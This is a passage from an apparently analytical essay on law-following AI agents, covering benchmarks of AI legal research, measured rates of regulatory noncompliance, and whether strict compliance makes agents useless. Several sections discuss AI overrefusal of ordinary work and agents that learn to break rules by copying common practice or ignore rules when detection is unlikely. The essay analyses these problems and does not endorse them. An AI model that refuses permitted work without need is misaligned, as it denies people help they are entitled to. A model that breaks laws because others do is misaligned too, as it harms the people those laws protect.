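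Surani and colleagues also report a recall of 99.8 percent, but this measures only how much of the older list STARA found. Both searches used keywords, so both could have missed a crime with unusual wording, as the researchers acknowledge.

STARA was less accurate at reading statutes than at finding them. In a sample of 50 statutes, it described the forbidden conduct, the seriousness of the offense and the penalty correctly and completely for only 76 percent. Without the added headings, definitions and surrounding text, the same language model still found 99 percent of the known crimes, but only 58 percent of the provisions it identified as crimes were crimes. The researchers suggest that provisions that look criminal are easy to spot, but that telling a crime from a civil penalty is much harder.

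Hariri and Ho found a similar gap with older models. In the 30 answers they checked by hand, the search put the right section among its top five results 93 percent of the time. When the search found the right section, the model answered correctly only 77 percent of the time.

Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* says STARA now covers the Code of Federal Regulations and the statutes of all fifty states, though only invited users can try it. Surani and colleagues did not test STARA on federal regulations, which contain most of the details an importer needs.

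### Invented citations

Early research on legal AI focused on hallucinations, which include both invented laws and false statements about real ones. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two studies from 2024 and 2025. One found that commercial legal tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, and the other found that general-purpose models fabricated authorities far more often. In the test on federal crimes, Westlaw AI returned 121 provisions that do not exist, more than half of its output.

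Wholly invented laws have since become rare in the better systems. *Place Matters* (2025), which compared answers to legal questions about different places, found them in 0.5 percent of responses. In the other hallucinations, the AI cited a nonexistent section of a real law or described the law wrongly. An agent can catch a false section number by looking it up, but that check would miss a wrong summary of a real section.

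*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked each citation against a collection of Thai statutes. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, while Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a much weaker model, invented 53 percent of the sections it cited. A developer can therefore nearly eliminate invented citations to widely published statutes by choosing a strong model and checking every section number, but it is harder to stop a model from missing or misreading rules.

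### Newer models on finding and reading

The Thai test also measured how well models find the law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave them the facts of 500 court cases and a tool for searching the statutes in force at the time, then compared the sections they cited with those the court had relied on. The 13 proprietary models cited 69 to 88 percent of the sections the court had used (recall), and 36 to 61 percent of the sections they cited were ones the court had used (precision). When the researchers supplied the right sections, the models reached the court's verdict in 72 to 92 percent of their answers, so some errors came from applying the law rather than finding it.

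Using the wrong version of a law also caused errors. In 428 cases, an amendment had changed the rule since the decision. On these cases, thirteen models with publicly available weights scored an average of 0.45 points lower out of ten when they were given the current text instead of the text in force when the case was decided. Amendments that changed only the wording had no effect on scores.

Legal Research Bench tests AI models on American law. Attorneys wrote 413 open-ended questions and listed the points a correct answer needed, about nine per question. Incomplete answers got no credit. Drozdov and colleagues gave 13 models, all released between February and June 2026, tools to search the web and court decisions. Another language model graded the answers, and its verdicts matched those of most attorneys on about 87 percent of a sample. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9 percent of its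 answers fully correct. When partial credit was allowed, it scored 85 percent, so many of its failed answers were mostly right. But across all the models, 30 percent of answers missed at least one of the most important points.

Without search tools, Claude Opus 4.8 got 8.7 percent of the questions fully right. But more searching did not guarantee better answers. Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question, about four times as many as Claude Opus 4.8, and got 15.5 percent fully right.

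On questions about administrative and regulatory law, 32 percent of the models' answers were fully correct, compared with 27 percent overall. The share was 20 percent on questions that required the models to reconcile several authorities. The guitar purchase is more like these questions because wildlife, customs and sanctions rules all apply to it. Drozdov and colleagues did not evaluate the newer models from the Thai test, such as Claude Fable 5.1, so the best current score may be higher.

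*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code. Proprietary models got 80 to 90 percent of multiple-choice questions right, but experts rated the models' open-ended answers only about 50 to 70 percent accurate. The expert ratings are a better guide to how an agent would perform, because an agent deciding whether a door complies has no list of answers to choose from.

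*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and Park, 2026) studied fire safety rules scattered across linked documents. Conventional search often failed to collect the relevant parts, and search that followed the links did substantially better. When a key text was missing, models with specialist training were more likely to make up an answer. This is a particular danger for building work, where the missing text may be a standard the agent has not bought.

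Researchers have tested AI less on city and county codes, probably because the texts were hard to get. In *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) found that local ordinances were largely absent from machine-readable collections, and they assembled codes from 9,239 cities and counties. Their collection makes broad tests possible, but it does not show how well any model would do on them.

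### How human experts compare

Government attorneys miss rules too. The error counts in LaborBench imply that the Labor Department's attorneys had recorded about 660 provisions of the kinds tested. STARA found 135 more, so the attorneys' recall was at most about 83 percent. STARA's corrected recall was 89 percent, but the comparison favors STARA because only its discoveries were added to the list of provisions, so one that only Westlaw AI had found would not count against STARA.

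In a smaller comparison, two San Francisco city employees searched part of the city's administrative code for the boards and commissions it had created. In about two hours, one found 60 percent of the 35 known bodies and the other found 86 percent. STARA found all 111 known bodies in a larger search. Two people are weak evidence about experts in general, but the gap between them suggests that results depend heavily on who searches.

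Drozdov and colleagues do not report how attorneys would score on their questions. When attorneys graded the same answers, they agreed with one another on only about 83 percent of individual points, so some apparent mistakes by AI may be points on which lawyers disagree.

These tests do not measure the advantage that an experienced professional has. A customs broker who has imported hundreds of guitars already knows which agencies get involved, and can ask a colleague about an unusual inlay. But few people would hire a broker for one used guitar. Without an agent, the guitarist would probably spend an evening searching the web himself. An agent could be more thorough than he would be and still miss rules.

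### Forty rules for a bakery

Suppose an agent helps someone open a bakery, and 40 rules on food safety, wages, signs, waste and fire exits apply. If the agent finds each rule with a probability of 0.89, STARA's corrected recall, then:

- Expected number of missed rules: 40 × (1 − 0.89) = 4.4
- Chance of missing none, if the misses are independent: 0.89^40, or about 1 percent

To have a 95 percent chance of finding all 40 rules, the agent would need a recall of about 99.9 percent. At the Labor Department attorneys' recall of 83 percent, it would miss about seven rules and have about a 0.06 percent chance of finding them all. At Lexis+ AI's recall, it would miss about 28.

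The misses would probably cluster, as the illegal lobster crates might. For example, a keyword filter that left out everything on waste might make the agent miss eight rules at once. If misses clustered this way, the agent's chance of a perfect search would be higher than 1 percent. Legal Research Bench gives some evidence of clustering. If Claude Opus 4.8 had an independent 85 percent chance of getting each of nine points right, it would be fully correct about 23 percent of the time. It was actually fully correct 43 percent of the time, which suggests its mistakes were concentrated in certain questions.

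As with sanctions screening, a second search would help if it missed different rules. If it had the same recall and its misses were independent of the first's, the two searches together would miss an average of 0.48 of the 40 rules, and the chance of finding all of them would rise to about 61 percent. The agent could compare its results with the city's checklist for new food businesses, or ask an inspector what new bakeries usually forget, instead of repeating its own search.

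Recall may be lower than 0.89 for the bakery, because the agent would have to think of each subject itself, and many of the rules would be in regulations and city codes. But the baker may still comply with some of the rules the agent misses. The landlord may already have installed the right exit signs, and she may wash her hands as often as the health code requires without having read it. She is more likely to get into trouble over a rule she wouldn't guess from common sense, such as needing a permit to put a sign above the door. The agent should tell her which codes it searched, so that she knows what else to ask the city about before she opens.

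## How often people and firms break regulations

The baker's competitors have probably missed some of the 40 rules too, and they may be knowingly breaking others. An agent that obeyed every rule it found would behave differently from them. The size of the difference depends on the noncompliance rate, which is hard to measure and varies greatly between rules.

### What a rate counts

Suppose a city has 1,000 small workshops, and 100 of them illegally keep a fire door locked. Inspectors visit 50 workshops after complaints and find locked doors in 30. That is 60 percent of the workshops inspected, compared with 10 percent of all workshops, because the complaints led inspectors to workshops that were more likely to have locked doors. If they had chosen 50 at random, they would have expected to find locked doors in about five.

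Random selection doesn't correct for violations that inspectors miss. If half of the offending owners unlocked the door while the inspector was parking, random inspections would put the violation rate at about 5 percent instead of 10. Targeting inflates the measured rate and missed violations lower it, so a published figure affected by both could be too high or too low.

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, gives priority to deaths, complaints and dangerous industries, so the share of its inspections that find a violation is a poor guide to how often ordinary workplaces break the rules. Minimum-wage enforcement also relies heavily on complaints, and workers who fear losing their jobs may not complain. Researchers can instead compare the pay reported in household surveys with the legal minimum, but people often misremember their hours. Some data protection rules are easier to check. European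 law generally requires a website to get consent before it sets tracking cookies, and a program can visit thousands of sites and record which ones set these cookies before the visitor consents. This method does not show what companies do with the data afterward.

The measured violation rate also depends on the unit counted. A driver who speeds on one trip in ten has a rate of 10 percent when measured by trip, but a count of people who ever speed includes him just as it includes someone who speeds on every trip. Tax violation rates calculated per dollar give the most weight to the largest taxpayers, rather than weighting everyone equally as per-person rates do.

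Erard (2002), in *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*, observes that tax violations are hard to uncover, which lets people evade tax and has led most tax agencies to avoid estimating voluntary compliance.

### Random audits of tax returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, is an exception. It audits a random sample of individual tax returns and uses the results to estimate the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* gives the gap for 2022 as $696 billion, or about 15 percent of the tax owed. This figure is a projection that applies compliance rates from audits of 2014–2016 returns to later income. The IRS has delayed the update it planned for fall 2025.

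The 15 percent rate is per dollar, and the rate per person can be much higher. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, covers random audits of sole proprietors, who run unincorporated businesses alone. About 65 percent had reported too little business income, 7.5 percent too much, and 28 percent the right amount.

Even these audits miss a lot, and the IRS tries to correct for that by comparing its examiners. If one examiner consistently finds more unreported rent than her colleagues on similar returns, the IRS assumes the others overlooked some. It estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found on every return and raises the total to match. This correction increased the estimate of tax lost through individual underreporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. For sole proprietors' income, the estimate rose from $34 billion to $80 billion.

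The corrected figure could be too low because it leaves out any scheme that no examiner can detect. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers looked at returns with incomes above $30 million and generally found different problems than the regular examiners did. The figure could also be too high, because if the examiner who finds the most is sometimes wrong, the correction spreads her mistakes to everyone else's cases. GAO reports that the IRS doesn't know which error is larger. The sample has also shrunk from about 14,000 returns a year to a planned 4,000, which leaves fewer returns per examiner to compare.

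### When someone else reports the income

Americans report their income to the IRS much more accurately when someone else reports it too. Employers send the IRS a record of each worker's wages and withhold tax from every paycheck, and employees report these wages with 99 percent accuracy. People misreport about 55 percent of income with little or no outside reporting, such as a plumber's cash receipts. This income accounts for 47 percent of the tax that individuals fail to report, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. The IRS says that outside reporting raises compliance and that withholding raises it further.

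Outside reporting probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 1 percent and 55 percent. An employee copies one number from a form, while a self-employed plumber must add up a year of receipts and work out which expenses he may deduct. People who want to hide income may also prefer work that pays in cash. A better test would follow the same kind of income before and after outside reporting begins. Congress has made such a test possible by requiring outside reporting on digital assets such as virtual currency.

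Employers report their workers' wages to the tax authority, but most regulations have no similar reporting by a third party. For example, nobody sends the city a monthly report on whether a bakery kept its fire exit clear.

### Payroll tax for household workers

Americans who employ a nanny, cleaner or caregiver at home generally have to pay payroll taxes once the worker's wages pass a yearly threshold, which was $1,900 in 2015. Erard, in *Who Is Minding the Nanny Tax?*, estimates that only 5.3 percent of these employers filed the required form that year. He calculated how many should have filed as follows:

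1. In an average month, about 859,000 people did domestic work for a household, according to a national survey.
2. Many did so for only part of the year. By following the same people from month to month, Erard concluded that the yearly total was about 2.4 times as high. After a small correction for immigrants missing from the survey, it came to 2.1 million.
3. About 87 percent of them, or 1.82 million, earned more than $1,900 from this work.
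4. They had about two employers each on average, or 3.8 million altogether. Erard reduced this to 3.6 million because some households employed more than one worker.

Households actually filed about 191,000 forms. The International Nanny Association sponsored the study, and the number of employers per worker came from a company that prepares these tax filings. Erard calls his assumptions conservative, but step 4 probably overstates the number of required forms because the $1,900 threshold applies to each employer separately. A cleaner who earned $1,500 a year from each of three homes would pass Erard's earnings test and add three employers to the total, although none of them would normally owe the tax.

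Noncompliance is widespread even by a much more cautious count. About 637,000 people whose longest job of the year was household work earned more than $1,900 from it. Even if each had only one employer and no other household employers had to file, the filing rate would be only about 30 percent.

Compliance looks better when measured in dollars, probably because families with a full-time nanny file more often than families who pay a cleaner for a few hours a week. Erard estimates that households paid between 22 and 32 percent of the payroll tax they owed.

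The IRS's random audits of 2001 returns missed almost all of this problem. They identified only a handful of household employers who had failed to file, which would suggest that people had reported more than 98 percent of the tax. An examiner who checks the figures on a return has little reason to suspect that the family employs a cleaner. Random audits are therefore the best evidence only for violations that an auditor can detect.

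### Water permits

Factories and sewage plants that discharge into American rivers and lakes need a permit that limits what they release. The US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* reports that 20.3 percent of facilities with individual permits were in "significant noncompliance" in fiscal 2018, falling to 9.3 percent by fiscal 2023. The category excludes minor violations but includes both serious pollution above the permitted limits and failure to submit reports, so a facility can be counted without having exceeded its pollution limits.

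The rate leaves out permits for which the government's database is incomplete. At the end of fiscal 2022, about 44,000 of some 46,000 permits had complete data. If all the other 2,000 facilities had been in significant noncompliance, the 2023 rate would have been about 13 percent, so the missing data cannot explain most of the fall. The rate also leaves out facilities that have no permit, which is a larger gap. For example, View, a glass manufacturer, discharged about 250,000 gallons of wastewater a day from its Mississippi plant for nine years without the permit it needed.

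### Speeding in Great Britain

In 2024, 43 percent of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and 44 percent did so on motorways, but only 9 percent did on single carriageways with the national speed limit, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*. The figures come from automatic counters under the road that record the speed of every passing car, so they avoid the bias of targeted policing. Officials exclude sites with junctions, hills, sharp bends or speed cameras because they want to know how fast people drive when nothing slows them down. The department warns that the results are not estimates for the whole road network, where traffic and cameras reduce speeds.

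A rate per passing car also differs from a rate per driver. In research by the road safety charity IAM RoadSmart, 61 percent of people admitted breaking a 30 mph limit in the past year. The true share is probably higher, since some people forget and others won't admit it.

The number of official penalties is a misleading guide to the trend in violations. The number of drivers who received penalty points for speeding on roads other than motorways rose 38 percent, from 678,367 in 2022 to 939,519 in 2025, although IAM RoadSmart's press release gives the increase as 32 percent. Yet Road Safety GB's *Speed limit compliance increases in 2024* (2025) reports that the share of cars that traffic counters recorded over the limit on 30 mph roads fell from 51 percent in 2018 to 43 percent in 2024. The police probably caught a larger share of offenders. An agent that relied on the number of penalties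 would have concluded that speeding had become more common.

### Why people break rules

People may break a rule because they don't know about it, obeying it takes too much time or money, they prefer to ignore it and expect no consequences, or they cannot obey it. A high violation rate alone doesn't show which reason applies. GAO notes that the IRS lacks the data to separate deliberate evasion from honest mistakes, and that the distinction is often unclear.

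If sole proprietors misreported their income only because they were confused, they should sometimes report too much and sometimes too little. In the random audits, those who reported too little were off by about $13,500 on average, and those who reported too much by about $3,500. Given the number of people in each group, sole proprietors left out about $33 for every extra dollar they reported by mistake, which is hard to explain by confusion alone. This doesn't prove that most of them lied, because someone who keeps poor records can easily forget a cash payment, and people probably check more carefully for mistakes that cost them money.

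Ignorance seems to matter more for household workers. Many families think that their cleaner is self-employed and that they therefore owe nothing. In a 2015 survey, more than 60 percent of the workers the government classified as household employees described themselves as self-employed. An IRS official told Congress in 1993 that domestic workers are almost always employees of the household, but Erard found that the agency's guides don't plainly tell families this. When a payroll company asked the IRS to rule on a wide range of arrangements, the IRS ruled that the worker was an employee in every case. Still, a family that saves money by calling its cleaner self-employed has little reason to look up the rule.

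A change to the household payroll form offers a rough test of whether paperwork keeps families from complying. Before 1995, families had to file a separate form every quarter. Congress replaced this with one form attached to the annual tax return, hoping more people would comply. Instead, the number of filers fell by about 40 percent in the first year, and by 2015 it was lower still. Congress had also raised the wage threshold, which excused some families, but Erard says few of them had been filing anyway. The new system could also leave a family with one large year-end tax bill, which may have discouraged some people. The episode is therefore weak evidence against the paperwork explanation, but it shows that a simpler form isn't enough to get more families to file.

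Better information may have helped wastewater plants comply with their water permits. Between 2018 and 2023, EPA ran webinars and sent advisers to small plants, and the rate of significant noncompliance fell by half. But EPA also brought enforcement cases and fixed problems in how states sent it data, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from teaching people the rules, and some of it may only reflect better records.

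Ignorance explains little of the speeding. Drivers learn the limits to get a license, and their cars display their speed. The low rate on single carriageways suggests that convenience matters more than respect for the law. The same drivers use all three kinds of road, but many single carriageways are narrow and have oncoming traffic, so driving at the 60 mph limit already feels fast. Obeying the limit therefore slows drivers down less there than on an empty motorway.

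Rules that people cannot obey are probably the least common of the four. For example, some states reject payroll filings that don't include the worker's Social Security number, which immigrants without permission to work cannot get. A family that has already employed such a worker owes a state tax it cannot report, though it could have avoided the problem by checking her immigration status before hiring her, as federal law requires.

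An experiment could separate ignorance from deliberate choice better than any of this evidence. The IRS could randomly assign families to receive a plain explanation of the household payroll rule, the same explanation with a warning that it would check, or nothing. If the explanation alone increased filing, many families had not known the rule, but if only the warning worked, they had known and hoped nobody would notice.

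### What an agent would change

An AI agent would address only some of these reasons. It could tell a family about the payroll tax and fill in the form, which would remove most of the ignorance and paperwork. It would not lower the tax or supply a missing Social Security number. If a family already knew the rule and wanted to pay in cash, a law-following agent would refuse to arrange the payments without the tax. The family might then stop using the agent for that job.

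An agent that obeys a rule most people break can also put its principal at a disadvantage. A family whose agent follows the law when hiring a nanny pays 15.3 percent of her wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes, part of which it may deduct from her pay. If most of the family's neighbors pay in cash, the nanny may prefer to work for them. A plumber whose agent reports every payment competes with plumbers who can charge less because they leave some payments out. An honest agent would make little difference for wages that an employer already reports.

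An agent could also learn to break regulations by copying common practice, without anyone intending it. An agent that learned to hire a cleaner from what families actually do would learn to pay in cash and file nothing, and one that learned a route on the Grand Teton from the GPS tracks of earlier record runs would learn to use the closed trail. A developer therefore cannot treat ordinary behavior as evidence of what the law requires.

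These rates don't support the "three felonies a day" claim, because many of the violations are civil matters or honest mistakes. They also don't show that the rules are bad. Erard estimates that about 95 percent of household employers fail to file, but a cleaner qualifies for unemployment insurance and Social Security through the payroll tax. Her employer saves money by not paying it, and she may not discover the loss until she is out of work or old. Whether a 30 mph limit is too low depends on crashes and journey times, which the counters don't record.

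## Whether strict compliance would make an agent useless

If most ordinary work were like paying a cleaner in cash, which a law-following agent would refuse to arrange, few people would want the agent at all. The argument that strict compliance would make it useless goes as follows:

1. The law contains a vast number of rules.
2. Ordinary activity often breaks them.
3. A capable agent will notice when it does.
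4. A law-following agent must then refuse.
5. It will therefore refuse much ordinary work.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that requiring agents to obey literally every law "may very well be overly burdensome", and they cite Gorsuch and Nitze's book in support. They also accept that their proposal would be much less attractive if it unavoidably made agents much less efficient.

### Whether ordinary tasks require breaking the law

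Strict compliance obstructs an agent only when a rule applies to its task and forbids the usual way of doing it. Most of the thousands of federal crimes have nothing to do with a task like buying a guitar, so the size of the legal code matters less than it seems to.

*Superintelligence and Law* describes a start-up whose founder gives three jobs to AI agents. One agent copies data from websites whose terms of service may forbid it. Another looks for product ideas in other inventors' patents. A third writes forecasts for investors, which could be fraudulent if they are too optimistic. These are normal tasks for a new company, and each raises a legal question. But the agents could also buy the data, license the patents and write honest forecasts. The example shows that ordinary work often comes close to breaking the law, but not that an agent has to break the law to do it.

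Measured rates of noncompliance show how people usually do things, but not whether they could do them lawfully. Most households with a cleaner could file the payroll form, even though few do. The argument that strict compliance would make an agent useless requires that the lawful way be missing or too burdensome.

Even a capable agent may also fail to notice some breaches. STARA missed some rules, and an agent won't refuse a task because of a rule it never finds. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. An agent with Westlaw AI's precision would raise as many false objections as real ones, so a less accurate agent could be more obstructive than a very accurate one.

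### Alternatives to refusing

The weakest premise is that the agent must refuse. It can often reach a lawful goal by lawful means. With the guitar from Lisbon, it has four options:

- Comply at a cost, by paying for the permit and waiting for it.
- Do the task another way, by finding a similar guitar with an ebony fingerboard that is legal to import.
- Warn the guitarist that the wood may be protected, and let him ask the dealer before anyone pays.
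- Refuse to buy the guitar.

A warning is enough only while the legality is uncertain or the principal still has a lawful choice to make. An agent that tells the guitarist the import is illegal but pays the dealer anyway isn't following the law.

Software can sometimes correct an illegal plan instead of abandoning it. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (2023) used recordings of real traffic to test a module that checks a car's planned speed against the legal limits. The module left legal plans unchanged and replaced speeds above the limit with the highest legal speed. One recorded car was first too fast and later fell below the minimum speed for the road, and the module raised its target to that minimum. This works well for speed because software can adjust it by small amounts. The agent can't make a similar adjustment to the guitar, because the wood is either Brazilian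 rosewood or not.

Even a low rate of mistaken refusals, which developers call overrefusal, would be a nuisance on long tasks. If an agent has a 2 percent chance of wrongly refusing each step of a 20-step task, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues note that overrefusal makes a system less useful without making anyone safer, and that people's acceptance of law-following AI may depend on how well developers balance it against the opposite mistake of failing to refuse when the agent should.

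### The speed-limit experiment

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues presented an experiment in which programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit. According to the Oxford Uehiro blog's *Strict-ish liability?*, a sensor recorded a car's speed during a commute, and 52 programmers wrote software that compared the recording with the limit and issued mock tickets. One group had to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent, which meant tolerating minor infractions, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

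*Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) describes an experiment in which programmers wrote systems to ticket a driver for speeding on a 66-minute drive. The limit was 55 mph, and the driver rarely exceeded it, never by more than 10 mph. The group enforcing the letter of the law issued 498 tickets, and the group enforcing its intent issued one. Asked whether they would want these systems to monitor their own driving, the programmers overwhelmingly said no.

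Much of the gap probably comes from how the programmers counted offenses. Some issued a ticket for every reading above the limit. If the sensor took one reading a second, 498 tickets would represent only about eight minutes of speeding, for which a police officer might have written one ticket. A speed limit doesn't in itself make each second a separate offense, so the "letter" group was adding its own interpretation. Another group received a specification that lawyers had reviewed, and its results still varied, though less.

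The experiment is good evidence that programmers can disagree about even a simple rule, but weaker evidence that obeying the rule is impractical, because a car that never exceeded 55 mph would get no tickets from either group. The car would need to aim slightly below the limit, since the test car sped up on hills even with its cruise control set at 55. If the whole drive had been at a steady 55 mph, driving at 52 instead would have added about four minutes. The agent would be slower than other drivers but would still reach its destination.

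### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide more direct evidence because companies have had to decide which traffic rules their software should obey. Tesla deliberately allowed some cars using its driver-assistance software to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which is illegal but common among human drivers. The cars could do this only on roads with low speed limits and when they detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists. After the US road safety regulator objected, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and removed the feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

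The regulator thus demanded stricter obedience from software than police usually demand from people. The recall also shows that obedience can be a small burden, because a full stop takes a few seconds and the cars remained as useful as before.

Google's early experience with self-driving cars suggests that strict compliance can make an agent less useful. In a 2009 test, one of its cars got stuck at a four-way stop because it waited for other drivers to stop completely, and they kept edging forward. In 2014 the project's lead software engineer said the cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when the surrounding traffic did, because driving more slowly could be dangerous. Both problems arose because the cars shared the road with people who broke the rules.

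Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Its cars mostly obey traffic law, so a service can be useful while complying with most of the law. But San Francisco gave them 589 parking tickets in 2024. Waymo said that a car may stop briefly in a loading zone when the alternatives are a congested street or a spot far from the passenger's destination. In 2025 it said it had made its cars more assertive because excessive caution had disrupted traffic.

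Waymo's cars have also broken traffic laws by mistake. In December 2025 the company recalled its software after cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, and officials in Austin reported that some cars continued to do so after an update. Those violations gained passengers almost nothing and put children at risk, which is a reason to make the cars follow the law more reliably, whatever one thinks about loading zones.

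A power failure in San Francisco the same month put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's software is designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but some cars first asked remote staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and waiting cars blocked streets. Waymo said it would revise the checks, which it had introduced when its fleet was smaller. An agent that consulted a lawyer about every legal doubt would face similar delays, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect that this would make it dramatically less efficient.

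### Working to rule

Workers sometimes protest by following every rule to the letter, a tactic called work-to-rule. In 1968 American air traffic controllers delayed flights across the country by keeping aircraft as far apart as the official standards required. Taxi drivers have slowed traffic in Paris by obeying the whole traffic code. These disruptions suggest that normal service had depended on breaking the rules.

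A law-following agent would probably lose less usefulness than work-to-rule suggests. Workers who work to rule want to cause delay, so they choose the most obstructive interpretation of each rule and stop looking for quicker lawful methods. A well-designed agent would do the opposite. But managers can end a work-to-rule by relaxing rules they wrote themselves, whereas the guitarist cannot waive the permit requirement for his guitar.

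### Laws written with discretion in mind

Legal scholars have debated since the 2000s whether technology should make people obey the law perfectly. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators wrote many laws assuming, without saying so, that officials would be lenient and use their judgment. Perfect enforcement makes such a law harsher than they intended. According to Kent Greenawalt, a legal philosopher whom O'Keefe and colleagues cite, officials adopt rules that nobody expects to enforce in full partly because broad rules are easier to draft and administer.

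Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. They propose that officials who automate one stage should deliberately keep human judgment or inefficiency in another. Red-light cameras already often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

Baseball's strike zone is an unusually well-documented example of a rule that is enforced differently from how it is written. If the batter doesn't swing, an umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the zone, an area above home plate that the rulebook defines. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) studies the seven years that Major League Baseball spent automating this decision. Umpires had never enforced the exact zone in the rulebook, and neither did the automated system that the league tried in its top division in 2025. In a 2024 survey of players and coaches, 8 percent wanted the machine to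 make every call, 38 percent preferred human umpires, and 54 percent preferred a system in which umpires make the calls and teams can challenge some of them.

Under the challenge system, which the league adopted for regular-season games in 2026, the machine's call is final. The players therefore accepted exact measurement, but only when someone requests it. This arrangement would be hard to copy for fishing or import rules, because no opponent is present to challenge a violation such as keeping an undersized lobster.

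Participants in the Cambridge workshop discussed a similar problem in European data protection law. If authorities replaced selective enforcement with automated monitoring of everything, rarely enforced rules would suddenly matter, even where legislators never meant officials to apply them so aggressively. Such concerns led O'Keefe and colleagues to doubt that agents should obey every law perfectly. Their earlier article adds that it is hard to predict how a law will apply, and that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

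These arguments are stronger against automated punishment than against automated compliance. A system that issues 498 tickets penalizes people and requires constant surveillance, whereas an agent that drives at 52 mph penalizes no one and doesn't have to report anything to the police. People can also still act for themselves. In a car with a steering wheel, for example, a driver can take over in an emergency. The law also often excuses a breach that prevents a greater harm, and an agent that took account of such defenses would be less rigid than the wording of a single rule suggests.

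The argument about legislators' intentions does apply to compliance. If a city wrote a broad ban on amplified sound because it trusted officers to ignore a quiet radio, an agent that refused to plan any picnic with a radio would give the ban an effect the city did not intend.

### Twenty rules for a food stall

A worked example shows which rules would cost the most to obey. Suppose a cook in an American city asks an agent to help her sell dumplings at a Saturday market. She expects to earn $300 per market day, or $15,600 a year, before compliance costs. The agent finds 20 rules that apply. The figures are invented, but many American cities have rules like these.

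| Rules | What obeying them takes | First-year cost | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 on registration, sales tax, labels and records | Forms and regular entries | $150 | Completes them |
| 6 on hand-washing, temperatures and storage | Equipment and habits | $600 | Orders the equipment and writes a checklist |
| 3 on permits and inspections | A six-week wait | $1,800 in lost earnings | Applies at once and postpones the opening |
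| 1 against selling food cooked at home | A licensed kitchen at $100 per market day | $4,600 | Tells her the price and asks whether to continue |
| 1 against stalls within 200 feet of a school | A different site | Nothing, if one is free | Refuses to book the first site and finds another |

The total is $7,150, or about 46 percent of what she expected to earn. The first 15 rules account for only $750 of this, and the kitchen for almost two-thirds. The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to the burden. An agent could obey most of them at little cost, but a single expensive rule could still make the stall not worth opening.

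The agent also makes some rules easier to obey. Without it, the cook might spend several evenings on the nine paperwork rules, and she might give up or skip some of them. The agent can find the rules and fill in the forms quickly, but she would still have to pay rent for a licensed kitchen and wait for the inspector.

She might decide that $8,450 is too little for a year of Saturdays and abandon the plan, even though the agent never refused to help. That loss comes from the law, not from the agent's design, and some of it may be justified if licensed kitchens prevent food poisoning. The agent would be useless only if there were no lawful way to open, which can happen in cities that cap the number of permits. In New York, for example, applicants for street food permits have waited for years.

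Suppose instead that she cooks at home without telling the agent, and it finds out when it prepares her sales tax return. If it refused to do any more work for the stall, she might not file the return, which would be a second violation. It would do better to file the return, tell her that the home cooking is illegal, and refuse only the tasks that would further it, such as ordering ingredients for her home kitchen. A strict agent can remain useful to someone who is breaking a rule, as long as its developer carefully defines which acts count as helping to break it.

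### Which rules an agent could ignore

If the agent may break minor rules, it needs a way to tell which rules are minor. Kolt and colleagues say that designers must choose which areas of law an AI system should follow, but that choice is too coarse for the food stall, because food safety law covers both the temperature of the pork and the size of the lettering on the label.

Several simpler ways to decide which rules an agent may ignore don't work. An agent that ignored rules when the risk of detection was low would be an AI henchman. One that ignored the rules most people ignore would help families avoid the payroll tax that pays for their cleaner's pension. The size of the fine is also a poor guide, because many small breaches, such as keeping undersized fish, can together cause serious harm even when the fine for each is low.

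An agent could instead follow a rule's purpose when the wording forbids more than that purpose requires. This would allow the quiet radio, but it would also give a great deal of discretion to an agent working for someone who benefits from a lenient reading. A police officer who overlooks a minor breach has no such interest in the result, and answers to superiors and the public.

Published official tolerances are a better basis because someone with public authority chose them. British police guidance, for example, generally recommends no action until a driver exceeds the limit by 10 percent plus 2 mph, which is 35 mph where the limit is 30. An agent could use such a tolerance to excuse briefly speeding on a hill. But 34 mph would still be illegal, and if the agent made it a target, thousands of cars would constantly travel at a speed the police meant to tolerate only occasionally.

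Most rules have no published tolerance, so the agent needs a default. It should obey when doing so takes little time or money, as with the stall's forms and thermometers, because a mistaken decision to ignore a rule could harm a customer or expose the cook to a fine. When obeying is expensive, the agent should look for another lawful way and tell the cook how much obeying would cost. The case for letting the agent break a rule is strongest when obeying would cause real harm or defeat the rule's own purpose, and the cook's wish to save $4,600 on a kitchen meets neither condition. Officials could make the remaining cases easier by ranking offenses by seriousness.

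## Laws that require a guilty mind and official lists of regulatory crimes

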